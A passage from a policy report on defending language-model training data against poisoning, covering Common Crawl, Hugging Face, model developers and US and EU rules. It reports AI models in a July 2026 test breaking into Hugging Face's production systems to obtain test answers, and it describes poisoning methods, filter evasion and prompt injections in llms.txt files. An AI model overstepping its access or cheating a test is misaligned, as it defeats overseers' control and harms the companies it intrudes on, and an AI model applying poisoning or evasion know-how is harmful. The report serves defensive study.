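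Skrenta's technical point is valid but limited. If the foundation cuts a page out of a WARC file, the file's hash changes, and a user with an unaltered older copy can no longer match it to the official one. All the later pages in the file also change position, so the index needs correcting. Researchers who cited the old version can't reproduce their results. Deletion would also destroy evidence, because a developer who suspects that a page poisoned a model needs to see exactly what CCBot saved and when.

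The foundation could still remove data by publishing a corrected file under a new name, with a new hash and a note of what it had removed. It has worked on converting 130 tebibytes of its oldest crawls into WARC, according to Common Crawl's *arc2warc conversion*, so it can produce new files from old data.

Removing a known poisoning attack could take fairly little work. The August 2026 crawl consists of 100,000 WARC files of just under a gigabyte each, so removing 250 scattered pages would mean rewriting at most 250 files, or 0.25 percent of the crawl. A large publisher's articles probably sit in a far greater share of the files, across more than a decade of crawls. Removing them would therefore take much more work, so the foundation's difficulties with the publishers' request are weak evidence that it couldn't remove a known attack.

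### What Common Crawl could change

The table compares five measures. The costs are rough judgements, since the foundation has published no estimates.

| Measure | Cost | What it would stop | Effect on copies already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of whole files | Low | Accidental damage and simple tampering after release | Holders can check them |
| Signed manifests | Low, but someone must guard the key | Replacement of a file together with its hash | Holders can check them |
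| Irregular crawl dates | Low to moderate | Some short-lived edits | None |
| A list of withdrawn pages | Staff time to assess reports | Further use of known poison | Effective if holders apply it |
| Notices to dataset makers | Low | Known poison in derived datasets | Effective if makers reissue their data |

Common Crawl's WARC files already store hashes for individual records. The forum post *Combine individual downloaded warc.gz files?* (Boxman, 2024) describes using standard tools to check downloaded pages against these hashes. This catches accidental damage, but someone who replaces a page can also replace the hash stored beside it.

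In December 2024 Constellation Network (2024), a blockchain company, announced a stronger system for validating Common Crawl's archive and said that it would become part of each standard release. A blockchain is a shared public record that is very hard to alter, so hashes placed there would do much the same job as a signed manifest. In April 2025 Common Crawl (2025) wrote that it expected to deliver the integration "later this year". Its blog headlines from August 2025 to late 2026 include no announcement of the integration, and it is still unclear whether users now get hashes of whole files with each crawl.

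A signed manifest would be enough for this, without a blockchain. A manifest for the 100,000 WARC files in a crawl would take up a few tens of megabytes, and the foundation could also make one for every old crawl. The case for doing so has grown since April 2026, when the foundation began placing copies of its crawls on Hugging Face, because users may now want to compare files from the two sources.

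Users would still have to run the check. According to NVIDIA's *Common Crawl*, when the company's download tool resumes an interrupted job, it skips any completed file that isn't empty. That test would not reveal whether somebody had altered the file on the user's disk.

Common Crawl's crawls follow a fairly regular calendar. From April to August 2026, each crawl started between the 2nd (Common Crawl, *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026) and the 10th of the month (Common Crawl, *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026) and lasted two to three weeks.

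Irregular dates would help less here than at Wikipedia. Suppose a site deletes a bad comment after one day, and CCBot visits the page on a random day of a 14-day crawl. The comment has about a 7 percent chance of getting into the archive. If the visit could fall on any day of the month, the chance would drop to about 3 percent, but the attacker could post again. Many pages have no one to delete anything, and the owner of a malicious site can leave the poison up for years.

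A list of withdrawn pages would avoid most of the conflict between preserving the archive and correcting it, because the files would stay unchanged and users would skip the listed pages. Common Crawl's index already records where each page sits in the archive, as Hugging Face explains in a guide to its copy, so each entry on the list could give that location, along with the date and reason for withdrawal.

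The closest existing tool is the Opt-Out Registry, which Common Crawl (2025) set up to alert users to publishers' legal requests. Common Crawl has since marked the announcement as obsolete, but Skrenta (2026) wrote in *Q2 2026 Update* that work on the registry continues. The registry is too coarse for poisoning because it lists whole domains, with no way to withdraw a single bad page from a useful site. News Media Alliance also complains that Common Crawl puts the registry among 27 links at the bottom of its home page and never tells users to exclude the listed material.

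A withdrawal list has limits. Makers of derived datasets can apply it only if they have kept a provenance record for each document, such as its address and crawl date. If an attacker posted the same text on other sites, the list would miss those copies until someone reported them. Attackers could also use the list to see which of their pages had been found. It would not help publishers, who object that the text remains available.

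Common Crawl could also label pages at higher risk of poisoning. It already distributes quality and topic labels made with IBM's GneissWeb, which users can apply without changing the archive. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages with open comment forms and pages where new comments have appeared since an earlier crawl. Common Crawl could check for new comments on the about two thirds of pages it has visited before, because it has the old copies. A developer could then drop the comments and keep the article.

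**Notices.** The foundation could also post poisoning warnings in Common Crawl's *Errata*, which lists faults in the data with the first and last crawl that each one affects. Its entries currently concern things like missing headers. Reaching the people who hold copies would be harder, since anyone can download the archive without telling the foundation. Mozilla recommended in 2024 that Common Crawl require AI developers to acknowledge their use of it, which would also make them easier to reach. Even without such a rule, the foundation knows who makes C4, FineWeb and the other main derived datasets, and warning those dozen or so maintainers would cover a lot of the later training on Common Crawl data.

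Neither a notice nor a list would repair a model that has already been trained. Its developer would have to decide whether to retrain it.

### What the foundation knows and why it might act

Common Crawl can search its archive for hostile material. In 2026 its staff did so on a small scale, analysing 584,107 llms.txt files, which websites publish as guidance for language models. A few contained prompt injections, which are hidden or misleading instructions meant for AI systems that read them. Such injections are often recognisable from their wording, but a planted sentence praising one carmaker isn't, so the foundation would depend on developers and outside researchers to report what they find in finished models.

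Common Crawl has little reason to act, because the benefit would go mostly to other people's models. It argued in a submission to a British consultation on copyright and AI that whoever trains on the data, not the archive, should apply any opt-outs. By the same reasoning, developers would have to deal with poisoned data. That position is defensible for an archive with 18 staff, but it means that each developer has to repeat work that Common Crawl could do once. It is still unclear who should pay for that work.

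Outside pressure has had some effect on Common Crawl. It created the Opt-Out Registry after publishers sent it legal demands, and those publishers can still sue it. Nobody has put similar pressure on it over poisoning.

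## Hugging Face and other dataset hosts

Many developers get FineWeb and other datasets derived from Common Crawl through Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models for anyone to download. A host has more control over a dataset than Common Crawl has over a crawl it has already released. Hugging Face holds the official copy, keeps the earlier versions and decides who can have an account. It also writes the standard download tool and sets its defaults. It can put a warning on a dataset's page or take the page down, but it can't change the copies that people already have.

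Hosts also distribute data that didn't come from a web crawl, such as the fine-tuning data that small teams often publish on Hugging Face. Souly and colleagues made models comply with harmful requests by poisoning fine-tuning data. Nobody knows how many models depend on the platform, partly because people can download most public datasets without an account.

### What the platform checks

Hugging Face normally stores each dataset in a repository, a folder with a full history of its changes. Repositories run on Git, the version-control software that most programmers use, and each saved change is called a "commit". The table lists the features that are relevant to poisoning.

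| Feature | On by default? | Use against poisoned text |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes and version history | Yes | Users can detect later changes |
| Pinning a download to one version | No | Keeps later changes out |
| Signed commits | No | Show whose key signed a change |
| Malware scanning | Yes | None |
| Scans for unsafe model files | Yes | None |
| Gated access | No | Gives the owner a list of users to warn |
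| Dataset card | No, the owner writes it | Can record where the data came from |
| Machine-readable metadata | For many datasets | Programs can read a dataset's details |

The automatic scans check for malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company runs every file through a scanner at each commit. If the scanner flags a file, Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it. Cisco supplies this scanning for public files. Two security companies also check model files, some of which can run code on the computer of anyone who opens them. JFrog's scanner detects malicious behaviour in models, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, and Protect AI's catches exploits in several common file formats.

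None of these tools would flag a planted sentence, since plain text contains nothing to run. They don't always catch malicious code in time either. In May 2026 a repository impersonating OpenAI reached Hugging Face's trending list before anyone found its malware, according to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*.

Signed commits address a different problem, impersonation. Git lets people put any name on a change, and Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of submitting one as Elon Musk. Hugging Face controls who can upload to a repository, and a signature also ties the change to a particular person's secret key. To get a "Verified" badge, a contributor has to install encryption software, create a pair of keys, upload the public one and sign each commit.

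Checking a signature outside the Hugging Face website is harder because the site has no common place to find other people's public keys, according to the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*. A signature also isn't evidence of good intentions, since someone who publishes a poisoned dataset on purpose can sign it too.

Gated access requires users to log in and share their contact details with a dataset's owner before they can download it. Owners mostly use it for sensitive or licensed material. Careful owners explain on the dataset card how they collected and filtered the data. Hugging Face also generates metadata for many datasets in Croissant, a common format that lets programs read a dataset's structure and can include file hashes. The card and the metadata can hold part of a provenance record, but they are only as accurate as the information the owner supplies.

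Many contributors skip documentation when it's optional. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis by Liang and colleagues of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face. It found that only 44.2 percent of models had a model card, the equivalent of a dataset card, and that the cards varied widely in structure and content. The analysis dates from 2024 and covers models, so the figure for datasets today could be quite different. The stricter version of Re-LAION-5B, a well-known dataset, had no card in mid-2026.

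It is unclear how many contributors sign their commits or how many users pin their downloads. Other optional checks have a poor record. Carlini and colleagues found that most of the popular download scripts for two older datasets ignored the hashes that came with the data.

### A dataset that changes after approval

Suppose a developer reviews a dataset of 1,000 text files on 1 March and approves it. On 10 March someone steals the maintainer's login and replaces one file with a version containing 250 poisoned documents. On 20 March the developer downloads the dataset for training.

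The "revision" setting in the download tool determines which version the developer gets. Hugging Face's *Downloading files* lists it as optional. If the developer leaves it blank, the tool fetches the latest version, which has 999 approved files and the poisoned one. The developer would see no warning, because the malware scan finds nothing and an altered file looks like any other update. If the maintainer had always signed commits, the missing signature would be a clue, but only to someone who checked the commit history.

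A developer who pins the download gets the approved version. On 1 March they copy the current commit's 40-character hash and enter it as the revision. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* notes that the hash must be given in full, not as the seven-character abbreviation that programmers often use. The tool also accepts a branch or tag name, but these offer less protection because whoever controls the repository can point them at a different version.

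One short string can stand for the whole dataset because of how Git computes it:

commit hash = hash(list of files with their hashes, previous commit, author, date, message)

Any change to a file therefore also changes the commit hash, so the hash serves much the same purpose as a manifest. The hash uses SHA-1, which shares MD5's weakness, but that weakness wouldn't help an attacker who has to match the maintainer's own file.

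The request for a particular commit still goes to Hugging Face's servers, so the developer is trusting the company to return the right files. They can check by hashing the files and comparing the results with a list of hashes they saved on 1 March. This takes little work because, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the download tool already names each stored file after its hash. The platform's newer "buckets" storage doesn't use Git, according to the same documentation, so a developer can't pin a bucket's contents to a commit.

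Pinning keeps out corrections as well as attacks. If the dataset was already poisoned on 1 March, the developer will keep using the poisoned version after the maintainer has cleaned the dataset. Pinning also does little against split-view poisoning, since pinning Re-LAION-5B fixes only the list of links, not the images they lead to.

The developer therefore has to update from time to time, and file hashes make that easier. In the example, 999 of the 1,000 hashes are the same in both versions, so only one file needs a new review. If a maintainer reshuffles or recompresses the data, every hash changes, and the developer can no longer use the hashes to tell which files need review.

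### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's own systems, where an intruder might be able to alter many datasets at once. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it had been testing the models' hacking skills, and that they had entered Hugging Face's production database to get the test answers.

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. It reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that users run on the platform). The company published a detailed report on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the report's finding that the only customer content the models accessed was five datasets, whose names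 and files suggested a connection to the test. Hugging Face found no effect on any other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

The models got further than the figure of five datasets suggests. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they also reached an internal database, production systems and a small number of source-code repositories, and obtained permission to write as well as read. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped, and no sign that the models had written to the database from the machines it examined.

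The hosted data was probably not altered. The models were searching for test answers, and changing training data would have served no obvious purpose. But this conclusion relies on Hugging Face's own investigation, which outside forensic specialists supported, and an intruder with similar access and a different aim might have tried to poison the data.

Developers who had saved a dataset's hashes before 11 July, when the models entered the production systems, could check the dataset themselves. Those who hadn't would have to rely on Hugging Face's findings or compare their files with hashes from the company's own servers. Dataset maintainers therefore have good reason to publish signed manifests somewhere other than the host.

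OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models. The company did not file reports on two other incidents involving its agents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Legal scholars disagree about whether it had to report the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that the Act probably didn't apply, because it exempts testing before a model goes on the market. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies.

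The duty to report applies to the developers of the most powerful models. Hosting data would not by itself require an organization to report an altered dataset it discovered, even if dozens of developers had trained on it.

### Removing a poisoned dataset

Hugging Face removes harmful material when it learns of it. In 2023 the security company Mithril Security uploaded PoisonGPT, a model it had altered to spread disinformation, to a page that imitated the research group EleutherAI. Mithril disclosed on the page that it wasn't EleutherAI, but not that it had altered the model. Hugging Face disabled the model for breaking its rule against intentionally deceptive content, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, but people had already downloaded it more than 40 times.

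The unverified first-person account *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up* (2026) claims that a poisoned dataset stayed online for six months and was downloaded 2,400 times. According to the account, Hugging Face removed the dataset within 48 hours of the writer reporting it in April 2026, but said it had no mechanism for notifying the people who had downloaded it. The page now returns a "not found" error.

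The account deserves some caution because its claim that Hugging Face doesn't scan datasets for malicious code conflicts with the company's statement that it scans every file. The rest is plausible, and a bare error message would be a poor way to handle a removal because developers can't tell from it whether the owner deleted the dataset for personal reasons or the host found poison in it. Hugging Face could leave a notice at the old address with the reason for the removal and the hashes of the affected files, so that anyone with a copy could check it.

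Contacting users directly is harder, but Hugging Face has done it before. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reported that after a 2024 breach of Spaces, the company revoked the affected login tokens and notified the affected members. To warn users about a poisoned dataset, it would need a record of which accounts had downloaded which version. The record would miss everyone who downloaded without logging in, and some users would object to the company keeping it. Owners of gated datasets already have a contact list, so they could send a warning the same day.

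Anyone can also upload a removed dataset again under another name, as someone apparently did with the original LAION-5B. Hugging Face stores files under their hashes, according to its *Downloading files*, so it could find exact copies by searching other repositories for the same hash. That search would miss derived datasets, because filtering or repackaging the text produces files with new hashes.

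Dataset and model cards have fields where owners can name the datasets they started from. If a dataset is found to be poisoned, Hugging Face could look up every dataset and model that lists it and warn their owners. A host can do this more easily than the maintainer of any single dataset, but it works only where owners have filled in the fields. The warnings also can't reach developers who train on the data and publish nothing on the platform, a group that may include the largest companies.

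### Stricter defaults

Automatic pinning would probably give the most protection for the least effort. The download tool could save the commit hash the first time a developer fetches a dataset, and keep using that version until the developer asks for a newer one. Package managers, which programmers use to install other people's code, commonly do something similar with a "lock file". Contributors would have no extra work. Users would sometimes miss corrections, so the tool would need to notify them when a new version exists and when Hugging Face has withdrawn the old one.

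Compulsory signatures would be harder to justify. A large organisation can manage keys easily, but a student who wants to share a few hundred example sentences might give up, or lose the key and be unable to update the dataset. Signatures would help against a stolen login if the thief couldn't add a new key to the account, but they wouldn't protect against a dishonest owner. A sensible compromise would be to require them only for the most widely used datasets, whose maintainers tend to have more resources.

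Limiting the rules to popular datasets leaves a gap. If the account of the six-month poisoning is accurate, that dataset averaged about 400 downloads a month, less than a tenth of what the stricter Re-LAION-5B had in one month of 2026. A threshold high enough to spare small contributors could easily miss it, even though its 2,400 downloads over those six months may have led to many fine-tuned models.

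Hugging Face could also review datasets before publishing them. Daily Security Review says mobile app stores have invested heavily in reviewing what developers submit, while AI platforms have not. It attributes the difference to the platforms' roots in academic publishing, where people valued sharing without obstacles. An app reviewer can at least run the program and watch what it does, but a dataset reviewer would have to recognise false or manipulative text with little help from automatic filters. The filter in Zhang and colleagues' test let through most of the faulty code.

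Review would also give one company a large say over what other people can train on. Many datasets contain false, offensive or hostile text for good reasons, such as training a classifier to detect it, and researchers who study poisoning need poisoned examples. Hugging Face removed PoisonGPT even though Mithril Security presented it as a research demonstration. The removal was reasonable because the model's page hid what the model did, but a reviewer making thousands of such decisions would get some wrong. A mistaken warning label would do less damage than a mistaken removal, because people could still download the data.

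Stricter rules at Hugging Face would not bind other hosts, such as Alibaba's Chinese platform ModelScope. *Source code for swift.hub.file_download* documents the download code in ModelScope's SWIFT training library, which lets users specify a branch, tag or commit hash but, like Hugging Face, does not require it. A developer who uses both platforms would therefore have to remember to pin versions on each. Contributors who found Hugging Face's rules too demanding could also move to ModelScope. This is another reason to start with changes to the download tool, which would require nothing from contributors.

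### What paying customers ask for

Hugging Face knows more about its datasets than Common Crawl knows about the web pages it collects. It can see which account uploaded a file, when the file changed and how often people download it. A sudden change to a popular dataset from an account that has never edited it would be suspicious whatever the text contained. But like Common Crawl, the company depends on outsiders to report most problems.

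Hugging Face also has a stronger commercial reason to act, because it sells services to businesses. Its guide to signed commits gives the growing number of enterprise users as one reason for introducing them, and its *Security* page advertises an outside audit of its security practices. A customer whose computers are infected by malware from a download finds out fairly soon and can blame the host. But poisoned text might cause trouble only months later, in a model trained on data from many sources, and the customer would struggle to trace the fault to one file.

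Security firms also have a reason to help Hugging Face detect malware. JFrog and Protect AI already sell tools for this, and scanning Hugging Face's files advertises those tools to many potential buyers. They have no comparable tool that reliably detects well-written falsehoods, so Hugging Face would have to fund most of the work on poisoned text on its own.

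## Model developers with open and closed training pipelines

Hugging Face can see who uploaded a dataset, but it doesn't know which models were trained on it. Only a model's developer knows for certain what data the model was trained on, and the developer also makes the final decisions about what to include. A few developers publish both the data and those decisions, but the companies behind the most popular chatbots keep nearly all of this private.

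The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, is one of the open developers. It published Dolma 3, the dataset behind its Olmo 3 models, along with the filters that produced it. Another is the Swiss project behind Apertus, a language model from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the project trained the model only on openly available data and released the scripts that prepare the data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release neither the training data for their main models nor the code that filters it.

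### What an outsider can check

Suppose a researcher finds a web page with a planted trigger on it and wants to know which models learned from that page.

| Question | Olmo 3 and Apertus | Main models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of each source did the developer use? | Look it up in the published data or scripts | Ask the developer |
| What do the filters let through? | Run them | Rely on the developer's description |
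| Has the data changed since release? | Compare file hashes | No public files to compare |
| Did the data include the bad page? | Search the data, or rebuild it and search | Ask the developer |

Ai2 released the filters for Dolma 3, which let Graf and colleagues estimate how many planted comments would get into the dataset. Nobody outside Google could make the same estimate for the data used to train its Gemini models.

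Even with open data, it can be hard to tell exactly what a model was trained on. Developers often sample from a dataset and repeat its better parts, so a page in the dataset may have appeared in training several times or not at all. Scripts rebuild the same dataset only if the sources haven't changed, so an outsider needs the exact version of each source as well as the code. An outsider also can't easily prove that a developer trained on the published files and nothing else. The most direct proof would be to repeat the training and get the same model, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that this doesn't normally happen. They want more research on training runs that an auditor could reproduce.

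An open pipeline makes an attack easier to investigate, but it also lets an attacker test a page against the published filters before putting it online. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend that developers keep their filters secret, even from most of their own staff, although they admit that dividing up the work this way could make the filters worse. A developer could compromise by publishing its data and ordinary quality filters while withholding any filter designed specifically to detect poison. An attacker could still learn something about the secret filter by comparing the published data with the original crawl.

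Closed developers seem to disclose less than they used to. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions about how companies acquire data and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

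When companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. A company can state there that it filters its data, but readers can't confirm this without the data or the code. The training data summaries that EU and Californian law now require are also too general to show whether a developer used a particular page.

### Records that only a developer can keep

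A closed developer could answer the researcher's question quickly if it had recorded each document's address, date and hash when the data arrived. At that point, it could compare the data with any hashes the publisher provides. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by more than one person for any change to a dataset, and regular re-hashing to confirm that the stored copy is intact.

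The developer then has to log what it does to each document. This matters more now that some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. The rewritten version has a new hash and may share few words with the original, so a search for the poisoned page's text could miss it. If the log links each rewritten document to its source, the developer can look up the page's address, find every version of it, and list the training runs that used them.

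Document records needn't take up much space. A document of 1,000 tokens takes up roughly 4 kilobytes, while an address, a date and a SHA-256 hash fit in about 200 bytes. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the records would come to:

100 billion documents × 200 bytes = 20 terabytes

That is less than a quarter of the size of the main files in one of Common Crawl's monthly crawls. A complete record of training would be far larger. Banerjee and Aarne describe one that might save the model's parameters and the batch of data used at every step, and they expect it to create serious storage problems. They also acknowledge that many of their security measures slow down the people who follow them, which discourages companies from adopting the measures.

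Crawl operators and public hosts cannot protect data that a developer buys or generates privately. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to examine purchased data especially closely, but suppliers don't yet have a good way to prove where their data has been. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers check fine-tuning data less carefully than web text because most fine-tuning data comes from private sources. Poisoning private data generally takes an insider, but an insider may also be able to study the filters and write poison that gets past them.

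A model trained on synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, can also pick up that model's traits, even when the text appears harmless and has nothing to do with them. This effect, known as subliminal learning, occurs only if both models descend from the same base model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend recording which model wrote each sample. If a developer later discovers that one of its models was poisoned, it can then find the newer models trained on its output.

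Sometimes the developer notices strange behaviour first and has to trace it back to the documents that caused it. Provenance records help only once the developer has a suspect document, so it first needs a way to estimate which training examples led to the behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne consider this an open problem. They think searching for the cause of one known fault, such as a tendency to write insecure code, is easier than searching for every kind of poison at once.

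### How far quality filters help

Developers already filter their data heavily because low-quality text makes models worse, and these filters remove some poison. Dolma 3's filters rejected most of the pages where Graf and colleagues planted comments, but largely because of the other text on those pages. An attacker could therefore get much more poison through by choosing higher-quality pages.

A filter's value against poison depends on the share of poisoned documents it catches. If 250 documents are enough to plant a behaviour, as they were for gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, an attacker has to get this many into the developer's raw data:

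documents needed = 250 ÷ (1 − share caught)

| Share of poison caught | Documents needed |
|---|---|
| 6.4% | 267 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

The first row is based on Zhang and colleagues' test, in which a public filter removed only slightly more of Poison Fountain's faulty code than of real code.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that even a filter with 99.9 percent accuracy isn't good enough. In their example, an attacker targeting a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, would need about 287 million poisoned tokens, or only 0.00029 percent of the total. They assume that 250 documents would still be enough to poison a model that large, although the largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters.

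The filter is stronger than that percentage makes it seem, because the attacker's work depends on the number of documents, and 250,000 is a thousand times as many as 250. If the new filter were added to the existing ones, someone planting comments would have to post over 6 million instead of about 6,300. The owner of a website that generates pages automatically might be able to produce 250,000, but that many pages with the same trigger would be easier to notice.

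A more serious problem is that there may be no filter that catches well-crafted poisoned data. For several recent attacks, Banerjee and Aarne know of no detection technique. One of these, Phantom Transfer, targets fine-tuning data. In the Phantom Transfer experiment, a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked still failed to filter out the poisoned samples.

The formula also assumes that the filter has an independent chance of catching each document. Documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or almost none. An attacker who can test documents against the filter will keep rewriting them until it catches almost none.

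Stricter filtering also removes good text. If a filter wrongly discards 1 percent of a 100-trillion-token dataset, the developer loses a trillion tokens to remove fewer than 300 million poisoned ones. Strict hash checks on the image datasets had a similar drawback.

Closed developers may have much better filters than the public ones, and secrecy makes it harder for attackers to test poisoned data against them. These developers could provide evidence that their filters are effective without revealing how they work. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers plant known bad samples in their own data to see whether the filters catch them. A company could publish the measured catch rate for its customers, ideally with an outside group choosing the samples.

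### Government guidance and defence contracts

The US government has so far relied mainly on advice, including the voluntary data security guidance that the NSA and its partners issued in May 2025. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review this guidance. Many of these organisations buy their models, so they could use the guidance to question a supplier but couldn't apply most of it to the supplier's training data.

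Banerjee and Aarne propose that the National Institute of Standards and Technology issue more detailed standards, which would also be voluntary. The lowest of three levels would protect against attackers with up to $1 million and about ten skilled people. Web poisoning can cost far less than that, as the prices of expired domains in the image datasets showed.

They also want the government to pay security firms to attack frontier models in exercises, but they are unsure how these exercises could test the poisoning of pretraining data. Nobody can tell whether such an attack worked until the later stages of training are finished, because the planted behaviour has to survive all of them.

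Defence contracts could make some of this advice mandatory. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act, requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires. The framework must cover "data poisoning risks", and the law counts the data used to develop a system as part of that system. The department must then add the framework to its contract rules for companies that develop or host AI for it.

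If the department buys the same model that a company sells to everyone else, a rule about that model's training data would protect all of the company's customers. But the law leaves a lot of room for a weaker result. It doesn't mention hashes or provenance records, and it requires the department to tailor the rules narrowly and weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. It sets no deadline for finishing the framework, only one for a progress report to Congress, which was due in June 2026.

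Congress wants the framework to build on the department's existing certification scheme for contractors. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, that scheme applies to companies that handle certain categories of regulated data. Public web text needs no protection from theft, but it may already be poisoned when a contractor collects it, and keeping the contractor's copy secure would not remove the poison.

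A neighbouring provision, Section 1512, covers the department's own use of AI and requires a security policy that addresses data poisoning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. This could make the department a better-informed buyer, but it puts no direct duty on developers.

### Sharing findings between developers

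A developer that finds a poisoned page could warn the others before they train on it. A channel for such warnings already exists at the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives data poisoning as an example of what the agreement covers.

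It is unclear whether anyone has used the agreement to share information about poisoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members have successfully shared information, and mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. It doesn't describe any poisoning case, but the exchange is confidential, so there may have been some.

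The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. That would help xAI, for example, but would leave out crawl operators and dataset maintainers, who could deal with a poisoned page closer to its source. Banerjee and Aarne propose a government-run centre for similar sharing among AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies, but their list of members also omits both groups. If a Forum member finds poison in FineWeb and tells only other members, everyone else who downloads FineWeb will still get it.

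Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may discourage some sharing. Banerjee and Aarne warn that existing legal protections may not cover information about attacks such as poisoning. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) calls antitrust fears a central reason that developers don't cooperate more on AI risks. The article recommends legislation that its writers helped develop, so they have a stake in that conclusion.

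Their main example is distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's. Meserole has said that Forum members discussed how to identify distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, not how to counter it. Sharing warnings about poisoning seems to carry less antitrust risk. The Forum already lists poisoning as a subject for sharing and says its system ensures antitrust compliance. A warning that a certain web address served poisoned text on 3 March, for example, would also contain no prices or product plans.

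Acting together on a warning could be harder to defend. If three developers find poison in data from the same supplier and agree to stop buying from it, the supplier might call this a boycott and sue.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in July, would settle only part of this. It would exempt sharing information about certain AI security risks from antitrust law, and its definitions mention backdoors, manipulated data and compromised training datasets. But the exemption would cover poisoning only if it created a substantial risk of one of several serious harms, such as help with a biological weapon or loss of control over an AI system, or if it served China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Text planted to make a model favour one company would probably not qualify. A developer that finds a strange document often won't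 know who planted it or why, and if someone sued, it would have to prove that it met the conditions. The information-sharing exemption also doesn't permit boycotts.

A new antitrust exemption may not be necessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether existing law already allows competitors to cooperate on safety or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance. For poisoning, a short official statement that companies may exchange the addresses and hashes of suspect documents would probably remove most of the doubt.

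Secrecy may be the harder obstacle. A developer that reports a poisoned page reveals that it collected the page, which could matter to a company that faces lawsuits from publishers or treats its choice of data as a trade secret. The Forum could reduce this problem by passing on warnings without naming the company that sent them. Recipients would also need to have kept the addresses of their documents, because otherwise they couldn't do much with a list of poisoned pages.

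### Which measures pay for themselves

Developers have a stronger reason to prevent poisoning than crawl operators or hosts do, because the fault appears in their own product. Banerjee and Aarne note that a developer that couldn't remove a behaviour planted in pretraining might have to restart training, which they describe as financially catastrophic. Hash checks, screening and good records reduce that risk for the company that pays for them. But customers can't see this work in a closed model, so a company may struggle to charge more for it. A competitor that skips the work may also release a model sooner.

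These measures protect only the developer's own models and whatever others build on them, though a company with a popular chatbot still protects many people this way. Warning other developers could protect far more models, but the company that sends the warning takes on legal risk and embarrassment, while its competitors get cleaner data without either.

Publishing training data lets outsiders help find poison in it, but it also lets competitors copy it and copyright holders search it for their work. Ai2 and the Swiss institutions accept those risks because open research is part of their purpose. Outside researchers can best inspect the training data of models like theirs, which have far fewer users than ChatGPT.

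## The EU's required summaries of training content

A law can make closed developers publish information about their data. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many different tasks. The provider is usually the model's developer, and the duty applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market. It also covers open models, which the Act exempts from some other duties.

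Providers have to fill in a template that the European Commission published on 24 July 2025. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summaries are mainly meant to help people exercise their rights under EU law. For example, a novelist might want to know whether a company trained on pirated books. The Commission also hopes that researchers will use the summaries to study harms associated with the data, but neither the notice nor the template mentions poisoning.

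### What the template asks for

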